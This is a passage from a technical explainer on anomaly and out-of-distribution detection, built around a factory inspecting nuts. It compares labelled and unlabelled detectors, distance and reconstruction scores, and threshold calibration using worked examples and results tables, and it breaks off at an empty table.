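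The same pattern appeared in recordings of mobile phone spectrum, where the anomalies are radio attacks. Without labels, Deep SVDD caught 99% of two kinds of wideband attack and almost none of two kinds of narrowband attack. After training on one narrowband kind, Deep SAD caught at least 93% of both narrowband kinds but only 38% and 50% of the two wideband kinds. Training on a wideband attack kept wideband recall at about 100%, but Deep SAD caught only 3% to 6% of the narrowband attacks. So labels for one kind of anomaly may not help detect a very different kind, even when they don't make detection worse.

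Mixing shirts and sneakers in equal parts removed most of the loss in recall. Recall rose or held steady for every class except trousers, where it fell from 32% to 5%.

### Random photographs as stand-in anomalies

The factory could also use outlier exposure. In *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues trained detectors to separate one class of photographs from random web images that excluded the test classes. They compared an ordinary classifier with Deep SAD and with hypersphere classification, a variant of Deep SAD that uses exp(−d) as the probability that an input is normal, where d is its squared distance to the centre. Hypersphere classification keeps normal data together, whereas an ordinary classifier only has to put them on one side of a boundary.

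| Detector trained with random images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 30 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 95.6% | 85.7% |
| Deep SAD | 94.5% | 96.7% |
| Hypersphere classification | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Ordinary classifier | 96.1% | 97.7% |

The classifier did slightly better, contrary to the two-dimensional example with the nuts. On ImageNet it needed only 64 random images as stand-in anomalies to beat the best earlier method. Even stand-ins from a single class worked well. A classifier trained to tell automobiles from beavers was competitive at detecting things other than automobiles, although the test included no beavers.

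This is hard to reconcile with the Deep SAD experiments, where a classifier trained on one CIFAR-10 class of anomalies scored 63.5%. Training details may explain part of the difference. *Rethinking Assumptions* used batches of 128 normal images and 128 stand-ins, and randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the training images. The Deep SAD paper describes no such balancing. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues suggest unbalanced batches as one reason a similar classifier in earlier work scored only 56.1% on ImageNet, so balance may matter a great deal.

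One explanation for why so few images are enough is that photographs contain features at many scales, from fine texture to whole shapes, so each image gives many examples of what is not normal. In a test of this explanation, even slightly blurring the images that stood in for anomalies made detection on ImageNet fall quickly, and with heavy blurring hypersphere classification did better than the classifier. On MNIST, with handwritten letters as stand-ins, hypersphere classification was better at every level of blurring. Digits have little fine structure, so the nut example is a better guide for them.

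Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) found in *Exposing Outlier Exposure* that classifiers did worse than hypersphere classification when they had fewer than 32 stand-in anomalies or when the stand-ins were uninformative. Both approaches needed more stand-ins when many classes were treated as normal at once. Random photographs did little to help find defects in the industrial images of MVTec AD. They differ from a picture of an undamaged nut in so many ways that a network can separate the two without learning anything about scratches. Many strong detectors on MVTec AD use artificial defects instead.

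*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) directly demonstrates the bias in classifiers. The normal data were coloured digits that were either red or a 1, and everything else was an anomaly. A classifier trained with varied, unrelated images as stand-ins for anomalies reached an AUC-ROC of 98%, but one trained with genuine anomalies that were all blue reached only 75%.

### New defects in scanned parts

Open-set supervised detection tests this directly by training a model on a few anomalies of some types and testing it on types left out. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to three-dimensional scans of fifteen kinds of industrial part, including washers, pins and lock nuts. Each kind has 100 sound examples and 60 with defects such as scratches, dents and deformations. On average, only 1.2% of the points in a defective scan belong to the defect.

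They adapted DevNet and DRA to scans and tried each with two pretrained networks. DRA is a later method that learns separate representations for known anomalies, simulated anomalies and other departures from normal. Their own detector stores features of normal parts in one memory and features of known and simulated defects in another. The table gives average AUC-ROC for whole parts. For DevNet and DRA, each column gives the result with the better pretrained network.

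| Detector | Five labelled samples | Ten labelled samples |
|---|---|---|
| DevNet | 64.5% | 64.7% |
| DRA | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Detector of Liang and colleagues | 84.4% | 82.7% |

With five labelled samples, a version of the new detector that used only normal parts scored 83.1%, 16 points above DRA. Adding the known defects, the simulated defects and a step that discards defect features close to normal ones raised the score only to 84.4%, so nearly all of the detector's success came from distance to normal examples. The comparison does not isolate the effect of DevNet's training, however, because DevNet and DRA used features from pretrained networks, while the new detector used hand-designed measures of surface shape.

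The new detector's score for each point is

(1 − 0.3·s_A)·s_N,

where s_N is a weighted distance to the nearest normal feature and s_A is a weighted distance to the nearest defect feature. Suppose two defects both have s_N = 2. One resembles a known defect, with s_A = 0.5, and scores 1.7. The other is of a new kind, with s_A = 3, and scores 0.2. The formula therefore penalises a defect for being unfamiliar. Whether this matters in practice depends on the scale of the features, and the small gain over the normal-only version suggests that the penalty was mild on these parts. Doubling the number of labelled samples lowered the score for whole parts by 1.7 points, although it located defects better, with the AUC-ROC for individual points rising from 70.5% to 76.3%.

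### Checking whether labels help

A factory can run the same test as Ye and colleagues. If it has rejected nuts that are scratched, bent or discoloured, it can train with the scratched and bent ones, test on the discoloured ones, and then repeat with each of the other types left out in turn. For each type, it should compare the result with that of a detector trained without labels, at the same false alarm rate. An average across types would have hidden the missed boots in Ye and colleagues' test.

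It can also check how closely its labelled defects resemble sound nuts. By the image distance that Ye and colleagues used, a scratched nut is almost identical to a sound one, so labelled scratched nuts are probably more like the shirts than the sneakers. In that case, adding other kinds of defects is likely to help more than adding more scratched nuts.

The comparison needs a fair number of defects. Ye and colleagues prove how many validation inputs are enough to estimate the difference in recall between two detectors, but their guarantee is very cautious. It requires more than 1.2 million inputs for an error of at most 10 points with 95% confidence when a tenth of the inputs are anomalies. A rougher calculation is more useful. If a detector catches half of 50 defects, its estimated recall has a standard error of about 7 points. A test on 50 bags could easily miss the drop from 49% to 38%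 in the shirt experiment, but a test on 50 boots would almost certainly detect the drop from 92% to 29%.

A leave-one-out test covers only the defect types in the box. To guard against other types, the factory can run the detector trained without labels alongside the one trained with them, and reject a nut if either raises an alarm. If each has a false alarm rate of 2.5%, the combined rate is at most 5%. Staying within that 5% requires a stricter threshold for each detector than it would need alone, so the factory loses some recall on familiar defects.

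## Whether the distance needs anomaly-specific training

Detecting anomalies without labels may not require training a network for that task. The factory can take a network trained for another task, such as recognising everyday objects, run its pictures of undamaged nuts through it and store the resulting representations. A new nut's score is the distance between its representation and the stored ones. Because the network isn't trained further, its representations can't collapse, and there is no decoder that could learn to copy scratches. The method works only if the network's representations reflect scratches, and the argument for further training is that they may not.

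### Nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, guard an image classifier with the classifier's own representation. They scale each representation φ(x) to length 1, giving z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖, and use the score

rₖ(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest of the stored training representations. They used k = 50 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

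The main alternative summarises the normal data instead of storing them. It computes the mean μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how far the classes spread in each direction, and scores an input by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest mean:

D(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

Suppose a network describes each patch of a nut's surface with two numbers. The stored patches are (0, 1) and (2, −1) from the flat faces, and (10, −1) and (12, 1) from the thread. The table gives the scores of three new patches, computed with unscaled representations and k = 1.

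| New patch | Distance to the nearest stored patch | Squared Mahalanobis distance, one mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance, one mean per part |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), sound face | 1.4 | 0.96 | 0 |
| (1, 3), scratched face | 2.2 | 9.96 | 9 |
| (6, 0), unlike either part | 4.1 | 0 | 25 |

For the last patch, the nearest stored patch is (2, −1), at a distance of √(4² + 1²) = 4.1. The mean of all four stored patches is (6, 0), the same point as the last patch, so the single-mean score is 0. With separate means for faces, (1, 0), and thread, (11, 0), the variance around each mean is 1 in both directions, and the score is 5² = 25. Mahalanobis distance therefore detects this patch only when the groups in the normal data are specified, while nearest-neighbour distance detects it without them.

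Mahalanobis distance also assumes that each class roughly follows a bell curve with the same spread. Sun and colleagues ran a standard normality test on their classifier's representations, and every class failed it. Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't assume that classes have any particular shape. If k of n stored points lie within a distance r of a test point on the surface of a sphere in m dimensions, the density at the test point is about k/(b·n·r^(m−1)), where b is a constant. A larger distance to the kth nearest neighbour therefore means a lower estimated density. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on this distance gives the same decisions as the best possible classifier working from that density estimate. The proof assumes, much as SVDD does, that anomalies are equally likely anywhere outside the dense regions. Anomalies that resemble a normal class break this assumption.

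### Storing patches of sound nuts

PatchCore stores representations of patches because a small defect such as a scratch may barely change the representation of a whole picture. *CADIC* (Yang, Deng and Man, 2025) describes the method and adapts it to factories that keep adding products. Its frozen network, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, divides a picture into 28 × 28 patches, and the ninth layer describes each patch with 768 numbers. A patch's score is its distance to the nearest stored patch. The picture's score is the largest patch score, multiplied by a factor that depends on how crowded the stored patches are around the match. The patch scores also form a map that shows the inspector where the defect is.

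Any stored patch can match any position, so the score ignores where a patch belongs. A piece of thread in the middle of a flat face would match the stored thread patches and could pass, unless the surrounding context that the network mixes into each patch distinguishes it from them.

The 220 training pictures of nuts would produce 172,480 patches, or about 132 million numbers. PatchCore keeps only a representative subset. Yang, Deng and Man fix the size of the subset and update it as new products arrive. They find the new patch farthest from its nearest stored patch, and the two stored patches closest to each other. If the first distance is larger than the second, the new patch replaces one of the pair, and they repeat this until no new patch qualifies. For example, if the stored values are 0, 1 and 5, a new value of 9 is 4 away from the nearest one, while 0 and 1 are only 1 apart, so 9 replaces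 0.

They fed in the fifteen MVTec AD products one after another, with one shared memory, and reached an average AUC-ROC of 97.2%, and 89.1% on VisA's twelve products. Both figures are below those that Bauer lists for PatchCore, but learning products in sequence with a fixed memory is a harder task. The swapping rule may also keep strange patches too readily, since an unnoticed defect in the training pictures is by definition far from other patches and therefore more likely to be stored.

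The strongest evidence that industrial inspection can do without anomaly-specific training comes from Bauer's comparison, in which PatchCore beat Deep SVDD by more than 20 points on MVTec AD, even though both started from pretrained networks. However, PatchCore also scores patches while Deep SVDD scores whole images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

### Changing the score or changing the training

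Sun and colleagues separated the two effects for classifiers. They trained one network with the ordinary classification loss and another with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. They trained both without using any anomalies, then applied both distances to each network. The table gives FPR95, the share of anomalies wrongly accepted, averaged over five test collections for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

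| Normal data and training | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 37.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, contrastive | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 87.4% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet, contrastive | 63.2% | 38.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the training mattered more. Contrastive learning lowered FPR95 by 18 to 21 points, and switching to nearest neighbours lowered it by 5 to 9. On ImageNet, the score mattered more, with the switch lowering FPR95 by 25 to 33 points and contrastive learning by 16 to 24. Sun and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet's thousand varied classes, which fit the bell-curve assumption worse than CIFAR-10's ten.

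The CIFAR-10 averages obscure large differences between the five collections. With ordinary training, Mahalanobis distance beat nearest neighbours on three of them, including photographs of house numbers (FPR95 of 9.2% against 28.0%), but did much worse on the other two. Contrastive learning also had mixed results. On ImageNet it lowered the nearest-neighbour FPR95 for pictures of places from 78.2% to 59.2% but raised it for textures from 10.9% to 15.6%. The contrastive CIFAR-10 network also trained for 500 passes through the data and the ordinary one for 100, so the loss function may not explain all of the improvement.

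Anomalies that resemble normal classes remained hard to detect under the best combination. With the contrastive CIFAR-10 network, the nearest-neighbour score accepted 38.8% of CIFAR-100 photographs as normal, compared with an average of 11.1% for the easier datasets.

Without scaling representations to length 1, FPR95 on ImageNet was 61 points worse. Classifiers tend to give familiar images longer vectors than unfamiliar ones, and long vectors can lie far apart even when they point the same way. Suppose the stored vectors are (10, 0) and (20, 0). A normal image at (30, 0) is 10 away from the nearest, while an anomaly at (1, 1) is 9.1 away. After scaling, the normal image is at distance 0 and the anomaly at 0.77.

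*Mahalanobis++* (2025) applies the same correction to Mahalanobis distance, whose scores also depend strongly on vector length. After scaling, the representations fit the bell-curve assumption better, and the method beat nearest neighbours in every case the paper considers. Part of the reason Mahalanobis distance does worse on ordinary classifiers may therefore be vector length rather than the bell-curve assumption.

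### Shaping the space with prototypes

Contrastive learning improves detection as a side effect of separating classes, while other methods arrange the representation with detection in mind. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2022) introduces CIDER, which places all representations on a sphere and gives each class a prototype, a vector that stands for the class. A compactness loss pulls each class toward its prototype, and a dispersion loss pushes the prototypes apart. The aim is for unfamiliar inputs to fall into the empty space between classes.

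A single prototype suits a uniform class better than a varied one. Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, let the number vary. For a representation z and prototypes p, all of length 1, they model the probability of class c as

p(c | z) = Σₖ w_ck exp(p_ck·z/τ) / Σⱼ Σₖ w_jk exp(p_jk·z/τ),

where the weights w say how strongly the input belongs to each prototype and τ controls how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in angle. Training raises the probability of the correct class. A second term keeps prototypes of the same class together and those of different classes apart.

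Suppose two classes have one prototype each, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and τ is 0.1. An input at (0.8, 0.6) has similarities of 0.8 and 0.6, so the model gives the first class a probability of e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁶), or 0.88. An input at (−0.6, −0.8) has similarities of −0.6 and −0.8, and the model gives the first class the same probability. But the second input is 1.79 from its nearest prototype, while the first is 0.63 away. The loss depends only on the differences between an input's similarities to the prototypes, so the detector still needs a distance to detect that an input is far from all of them.

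During training, Peng and colleagues split a prototype in two when the inputs assigned to it vary much more than is usual for its class. They delete a prototype when the ratio

distance to the nearest prototype of another class / distance to the nearest prototype of its own class

is too low. A prototype 0.2 from another class and 0.5 from its own has a ratio of 0.4. The rule removes prototypes on blurred class boundaries, but a rare variety that lies far from the rest of its class also has a low ratio. Deleting its prototype could make that variety look anomalous. On CIFAR-100, the method improved on earlier detectors, most clearly in FPR95.

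Training can shape the representation without class labels. In *jBOT*, Tsoi and Rankin (2026) train a network on simulated jets, the sprays of particles that collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce. The network learns to predict one altered view of a jet from another and to fill in hidden particles. When they trained it only on the two most common kinds of jet, simple distances in the frozen representation could pick out other kinds. The loss includes a term that keeps jets apart by adding −ln of each jet's distance to its nearest neighbour. This term is 0.7 at a distance of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01, and it would be infinite if the representation collapsed completely, so the objective prevents the collapse that Deep SVDD's objective can lead to.

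### When further training makes features worse

Fine-tuning, which continues training a pretrained network on the factory's own data, could adapt the pretrained features to nuts. It can also destroy the distinctions that made those features useful. Many of them involve properties that don't vary among sound nuts or don't matter to the new loss, so nothing in that loss preserves them. Chong and colleagues found that detection got worse when they fine-tuned a pretrained network with Deep SVDD's loss at higher learning rates.

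Fine-tuning as a classifier carries a related risk. If the factory trains a network to sort nuts by size, using only pictures of nuts, recording that a picture shows a nut does not help the network with its task. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that supervised training on a single domain, such as one type of medical scan, produces representations that carry no information about the domain. Experiments on medical, agricultural and satellite images showed the same effect. As a result, a picture from another domain can have a representation similar to those of normal pictures. The paper's remedy, which works with various existing detectors, is to add a representation that preserves domain information. This again supports using general-purpose features.

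Better classification doesn't reliably mean better detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tests 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet and differing only in training recipe. No detector was best for every recipe. Average AUC-ROC rose with classification accuracy up to the network's original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending training images.

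### Many detectors under one protocol

In OpenOOD, the standard benchmark for detectors that guard classifiers, the best method also changes from one test to another. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tried to explain why. They compared 22 scores on four sets of normal images and sorted the anomaly collections into near, middle and far by their distance from the normal data, measured using a separate image model. For each condition, they identified the scores that were statistically tied for best.

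| Network | Near anomalies | Middle | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch | Scores from the classifier's outputs | Mostly distance-type scores | Distance-type scores |
| Transformer, fine-tuned from pretrained weights | Mixed | Feature reconstruction error | Mostly scores for what lies outside the main feature directions |

The distance scores here compare an input with class means, class boundaries or neighbours. The reconstruction scores are the errors from reconstructing the classifier's features with principal component analysis, so they are also distances.

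Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trace the difference to how tightly each class clusters around its mean. In the convolutional networks, the classes were tight and their means lined up with the classifier's weights, which suits methods that compare an input with a class mean. Reconstruction did better in the transformers, where the classes were loose. Dropping minor directions improved Mahalanobis distance on convolutional networks in 50 of 64 comparisons.

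They then predicted good detectors for a new network from its geometry alone. The predictor was trained on VGG-13 networks and applied to ResNet-18 networks, where its shortlist reduced the gap to the best available score by 55% to 80% compared with always using the strongest single score. But on 47 ImageNet networks, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well, so the method doesn't yet replace testing the detectors.

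Scaling vectors to length 1 improved Mahalanobis distance in 93% of the convolutional comparisons and 61% of the transformer ones, but the scaled version was rarely among the best scores on these small-image datasets. On ImageNet, it was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other, while the unscaled version was best in 6%. A ranking from CIFAR-10 can therefore be misleading for larger images.

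The strongest recent results on ImageNet with convolutional classifiers come from methods that use the energy score, rather than distances or reconstruction. The energy score is ln Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)), where fⱼ(x) is the classifier's output for class j. A low score suggests an unfamiliar input. For example, outputs of 10, 2 and 1 give a score of 10.0, while outputs of 3, 2 and 1 give 3.4. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) multiplies this score by a second signal. To compute that signal, it takes a statistic for each of the network's feature channels, such as the mean or peak response across the image, caps it at a fixed limit, and adds up the results.

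On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the energy score alone had an FPR95 of 57.5%. ReAct, which caps unusually large activations, lowered it to 30.8%, and ReAct with Catalyst lowered it to 17.0%. Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour detector reached 38.5% on the same architecture with contrastive training, or 26.5% with ReAct. The two papers report separate training and test runs, but their figures for the energy score alone differ by only one percentage point. Catalyst's advantage almost disappeared when the anomalies resembled the normal classes, as with CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

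The best-performing methods on factory images reconstruct features, and one of them, Dinomaly2, clearly beat PatchCore on VisA. Dinomaly2 and PatchCore both use frozen pretrained features, so the gain comes from training a decoder on top of them. On tabular data, TCCM, whose score is also a reconstruction error, ranked first on ADBench, ahead of a detector that compares each record with the training set.

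A direct test on robots shows that the choice between the two scores can matter little. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, tried to detect when a two-armed robot drops a cable in a data centre. They set every threshold using only successful runs, then tested on seven successes and nine failures.

| Score | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Overall |
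|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 80.6% | 45.8% | 61.0% |
| Autoencoder, distance from code to nearest safe example | 80.7% | 55.2% | 66.4% |
| Uncertainty of a model that predicts the next state | 87.9% | 95.1% | 92.0% |

Distance caught more failures than reconstruction, but the difference of 9.4 points is less than one failure out of nine. The predictive model did far better than both. Ward and colleagues suggest that it did so because it receives a history of images, joint positions and motor commands. A dropped cable may look ordinary in a single frame, and then no distance between frames can reveal it.

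### Whether distance answers the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, reject the whole approach of detecting unfamiliar inputs with a classifier trained only on normal classes. The user wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution. A distance score measures how far the input's features are from the training features, which does not always show whether the distribution is different.

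In one experiment, a network learned to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. The task hadn't required features that separate dogs from cats, and the network gave dogs almost the same representations as cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUC-ROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. No threshold or refinement of the distance can fix this, because the representation doesn't preserve the difference between dogs and cats.

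Irrelevant features are a separate problem, because even when the representation contains a revealing difference, hundreds of other directions add noise to the distance. Li, Lu and colleagues used both normal data and the anomalies themselves to find the best directions, and keeping only those raised the AUC-ROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that best revealed one collection of anomalies made others harder to detect, so a factory with no examples of defects cannot know which directions to keep.

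Their one-dimensional example shows how much knowing where the anomalies lie can improve detection. Normal readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and anomalies follow the same curve centred on 2. Distance from 0 then has an AUC-ROC of about 0.86. Ranking by the reading itself, with high readings most anomalous, gives about 0.92, the best any score can do. But if the anomalies had been centred on −2, ranking by the reading would have an AUC-ROC of 0.08, while distance would still have 0.86. Distance is less accurate on the anomalies that do occur but protects against ones nobody expected, which is a reasonable trade-off for the nut camera.

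More pretraining helps, but slowly. To estimate the best result any score could reach, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on labelled normal and anomalous features. When the anomalies were ImageNet-like photographs of new classes, even the largest network they tried, pretrained on images from across the internet, left an error of more than 5 points, which they call irreducible. That term is too strong, because a distance score can separate classes that a linear classifier cannot. If normal features lie near 0 and anomalies at both −3 and 3, for example, distance from 0 separates them perfectly, but no single linear boundary does. The measured error is still good evidence that the features lack some of the information needed to detect these anomalies.

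They also found that Mahalanobis distance improved steadily as they moved from the measured covariance toward one that treats all directions alike, although this described the normal data less accurately. Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance, which shrinks differences in directions where normal data vary a lot, and those can be the directions that distinguish an anomaly.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, replies that some failures come from the tests. Balachandran audited a document classifier's anomaly detector, which had an AUC-ROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The supposed anomalies were memos, but the classifier had been trained on memos and the stored normal data still included them, so the detector was right to score them as familiar. Balachandran deleted the memos, retrained the classifier and repeated the test, then did the same with three other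 document types. The last column shows how well a linear classifier trained with labels could separate the two groups.

| Treated as anomalous | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | Classifier trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memos, still in the normal data | 0.555 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Memos, removed | 0.937 | 0.924 | 0.985 |
| Résumés, removed | 0.880 | 0.883 | 0.992 |
| Forms, removed | 0.914 | 0.902 | 0.967 |
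| Scientific documents, removed | 0.862 | 0.849 | 0.959 |

Plain distances did well after the mistake was corrected, and the audited detector, which measures how the network responds when parts of it are switched off, added nothing to them. No detector without labels matched the labelled classifier in any of the 19 corrected tests. The size of the gap is only approximate, because the classifier uses the network's responses to having parts switched off, while the distances use its ordinary representation. Balachandran presents the finding as complementary to that of Li, Lu and colleagues and gives the same explanation for why Mahalanobis distance can suppress a signal.

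The reply doesn't support the results it might seem to support. Balachandran's check for this mistake looks for a group that a labelled classifier separates perfectly and distances can't. It flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of datasets, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the anomalies, and that pair is simply hard. The dogs in the three-class experiment were also absent from training, so detection failed for the reason Li, Lu and colleagues gave.

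This argument is weakest for a classifier's features, because training rewards them only for distinguishing between its classes. The nut camera's borrowed features come from a network trained on far more varied pictures, so they are more likely to respond to a scratch, though this is not certain. A few rejected nuts are enough to test this for the defects the factory already knows about.

### The cost of stored examples

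Nearest-neighbour detectors are flexible but need a lot of memory. Storing about a million ImageNet representations of 2,048 numbers each takes roughly eight gigabytes. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the examples and reduced k from 1,000 to 10 to match, FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. Scoring an image took 7.0 milliseconds, the same as running the classifier alone, whereas Mahalanobis distance took 28 to 36. A random 1% might work less well when some normal varieties are rare, because it could omit them.

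Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, object that the stored set still grows with the data and requires maintaining a search index. Their detector divides each class into clusters and keeps only the lowest and highest value of every feature in each cluster. It scores a new input by counting the features that fall outside these ranges, using the best-fitting cluster of the class that the network predicts.

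For the nut patches, the boxes run from 0 to 2 and from 10 to 12 on the first number, and from −1 to 1 on the second. The sound patch (1, 0) scores 0, and the patches (1, 3) and (6, 0) each score 1. A box needs two numbers per feature however many examples it covers, and updating it means widening a range. But it ignores how features relate. If two gauges always agree and read between 1 and 3, the box accepts (1, 3), the largest disagreement the range allows, even though the nearest stored reading is at least 1.4 away.

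## From raw scores to rankings, thresholds and error rates

The factory needs a threshold to turn a box count, distance or reconstruction error into a decision to accept or reject a nut. For the threshold to work well, defective nuts must score higher than sound ones, a given score must mean the same thing for every kind of nut, and the factory must know how many sound nuts it will reject. A detector can rank nuts perfectly without meeting the other two requirements.

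Suppose the factory makes equal numbers of small and large nuts. The scores of sound nuts are spread evenly between 1 and 2 for small nuts and between 5 and 6 for large ones. Every defective nut scores above 10, so AUC-ROC is 1. The factory has no defective nuts to test on, so it picks the threshold that rejects 5% of sound nuts, which is 5.9. That threshold rejects 10% of sound large nuts and no sound small ones. A small nut with a score of 5 would be very unusual, but it would pass. If the next order is for large nuts only, the false alarm rate doubles to 10% with the same detector and threshold.

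Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022), in *ARES*, trained an autoencoder on all ten MNIST digits and found that the same reconstruction error, 0.06, would be high for a 1 or a 9 but low for a 2 or an 8.

### DevNet's scores as Gaussian deviations

DevNet, which trains a network to output the score itself, seems to avoid this problem. Pang and colleagues argue that users can read its scores as deviations on a standard normal distribution and choose a threshold accordingly. In their example, the 0.95 quantile is 1.96, so an input that scores above 1.96 has only a 5% probability of coming from the same source as normal data.

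The 0.95 quantile of the standard Gaussian is 1.645, not 1.96. The value 1.96 is the 0.975 quantile, so only 2.5% of the distribution lies above it. The 5% figure is correct only if it also counts scores below −1.96, which DevNet treats as normal.

Even with the right quantile, DevNet's threshold would depend on an assumed bell curve, because its reference scores are random draws from that curve, not the scores of normal inputs. Pang and colleagues cite evidence that bell curves fit anomaly scores well on a range of datasets, but that evidence supports only the shape of the distribution, not its mean or spread. Training pulls normal scores towards the curve's mean, but nothing keeps their standard deviation at 1. The table shows how often a threshold of 1.645 would reject normal inputs if their scores followed a bell curve with mean 0 and a different spread.

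| Standard deviation of normal scores | False alarm rate at 1.645 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 2 in 100 million |
| 1, as assumed | 5% |
| 2 | 21% |

The spread on new data may also be larger than on the training data, which the network has already fitted.

The example also reverses a probability. Even with a correct bell curve, 5% would be the chance that a normal input scores above the threshold, not the chance that an input above the threshold is normal. If 10 of 1,000 nuts are defective, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate rejects about 50 sound nuts. Even if it catches all 10 defective ones, about five out of six rejected nuts are sound.

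In *Localized anomaly detection with a calorimeter normalizing flow*, Mendiratta, Weitz and Duarte (2026) used a network that maps the energy a photon deposits in a particle detector to coordinates that should each follow a standard normal distribution. On simulated photons kept out of training, the sums of the squared coordinates had the expected distribution except far in the tail. A threshold for rare false alarms lies in that tail, so they set it using the scores of simulated photons instead of the theoretical distribution.

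### Correcting distances for uneven density

Nearest-neighbour distances are not comparable across regions when normal data are dense in some places and sparse in others. Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026), in *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?*, work out how large the effect is. Where normal data have density ρ and vary in m directions, the k-th nearest of n stored examples lies at a distance of about

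dₖ ≈ (k / (nρV))^(1/m).

Here V is a constant that depends on m. If one normal region is a quarter as dense as another, its distances are twice as large when m is 2 and 15% larger when m is 10. A threshold that suits the dense region will raise too many false alarms in the sparse one.

The machine recordings that Wilkinghoff and Tan studied, from the annual sound recognition challenge DCASE, are an extreme case. Each task provides 990 normal training recordings made under one operating condition and 10 made under another, but the test recordings come equally from both. A recording of a healthy machine under the rarer condition therefore has few close neighbours in the training data.

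Dividing a distance by the typical spacing of normal data nearby corrects for this. Moya-Mota, Aguilera-Martos and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, apply the idea to sensor readings over time. Their detector stores representations of normal stretches of signal and computes

corrected distance = d / (α · local spacing + (1 − α) · typical spacing).

Here d is the distance from the input to the nearest stored example. The spacing of a stored example is its distance to the nearest other stored example. The local spacing is the average spacing of the four stored examples closest to the input, and the typical spacing is the median spacing of all stored examples.

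Suppose the stored values are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for a common nut and 10, 12, 14 and 16 for a rare one. Neighboring values are 0.1 apart in the first group and 2 apart in the second, so the median spacing within groups is 1.05.

| New value | Distance to the nearest stored value | Corrected, α = 0.25 | Corrected, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, normal for the rare nut | 1 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| 0.8, well outside the common nut's range | 0.5 | 0.62 | 5 |

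The uncorrected distance ranks the sound rare nut as more anomalous than the odd common one. A full correction reverses this order, while a correction at α = 0.25 brings the two scores closer but leaves the order unchanged. Moya-Mota and colleagues use 0.25 because a full correction can divide by a number close to zero where several stored examples nearly coincide.

On the 20 tuning series, raising α to 1 increased the average VUS-PR, a relative of AUC-PR that tolerates small timing errors, from 0.672 to 0.710. But the gains were concentrated in two collections of recordings, and results on three others got worse. In a step-by-step comparison on 180 held-out series, adding the density correction produced a statistically significant gain.

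In the machine sound tests, density correction raised the AUC-ROC of the best available system, and the gain was significant on the evaluation tasks. In their analysis of why it works, Wilkinghoff and Tan divide the distance to the nearest stored example by the average distance from the input to its neighbours. Taken literally, that formula would hide distant anomalies. With the stored values above and two neighbours, a value of 100 is 84 and 86 away from the nearest ones and scores 84/85, or 0.99, while the normal value 13 scores 1. The spacing should therefore be calculated from the stored examples, as in the formula of Moya-Mota and colleagues.

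### Correcting reconstruction error

Goodge and colleagues show that scoring inputs by squared reconstruction error amounts to assuming that errors have the same spread for all normal inputs. In their example, a factory is busy on weekdays and idle at weekends. Weekday readings are complicated and hard to reconstruct, so a normal weekday can have a larger error than a weekend on which a machine starts unexpectedly.

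Their method, ARES, compares each input with similar ones. It finds the ten training inputs whose codes are closest to the input's code and computes

r(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² − median error of those ten.

If weekday errors are typically 0.06 and weekend errors 0.02, then after the typical error is subtracted, a weekday reading with an error of 0.07 scores 0.01 and a weekend reading with an error of 0.05 scores 0.03, so the weekend reading ranks higher. ARES then adds half of a second score, which is high when the input's code lies in a sparser region than its neighbours' codes. This catches anomalies whose reconstruction error is too low to reveal them.

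The table gives average AUC-ROC for ARES and a plain autoencoder of the same design, when the normal data is either one class or all classes but one.

| Data | One normal class: autoencoder | One normal class: ARES | Many normal classes: autoencoder | Many normal classes: ARES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
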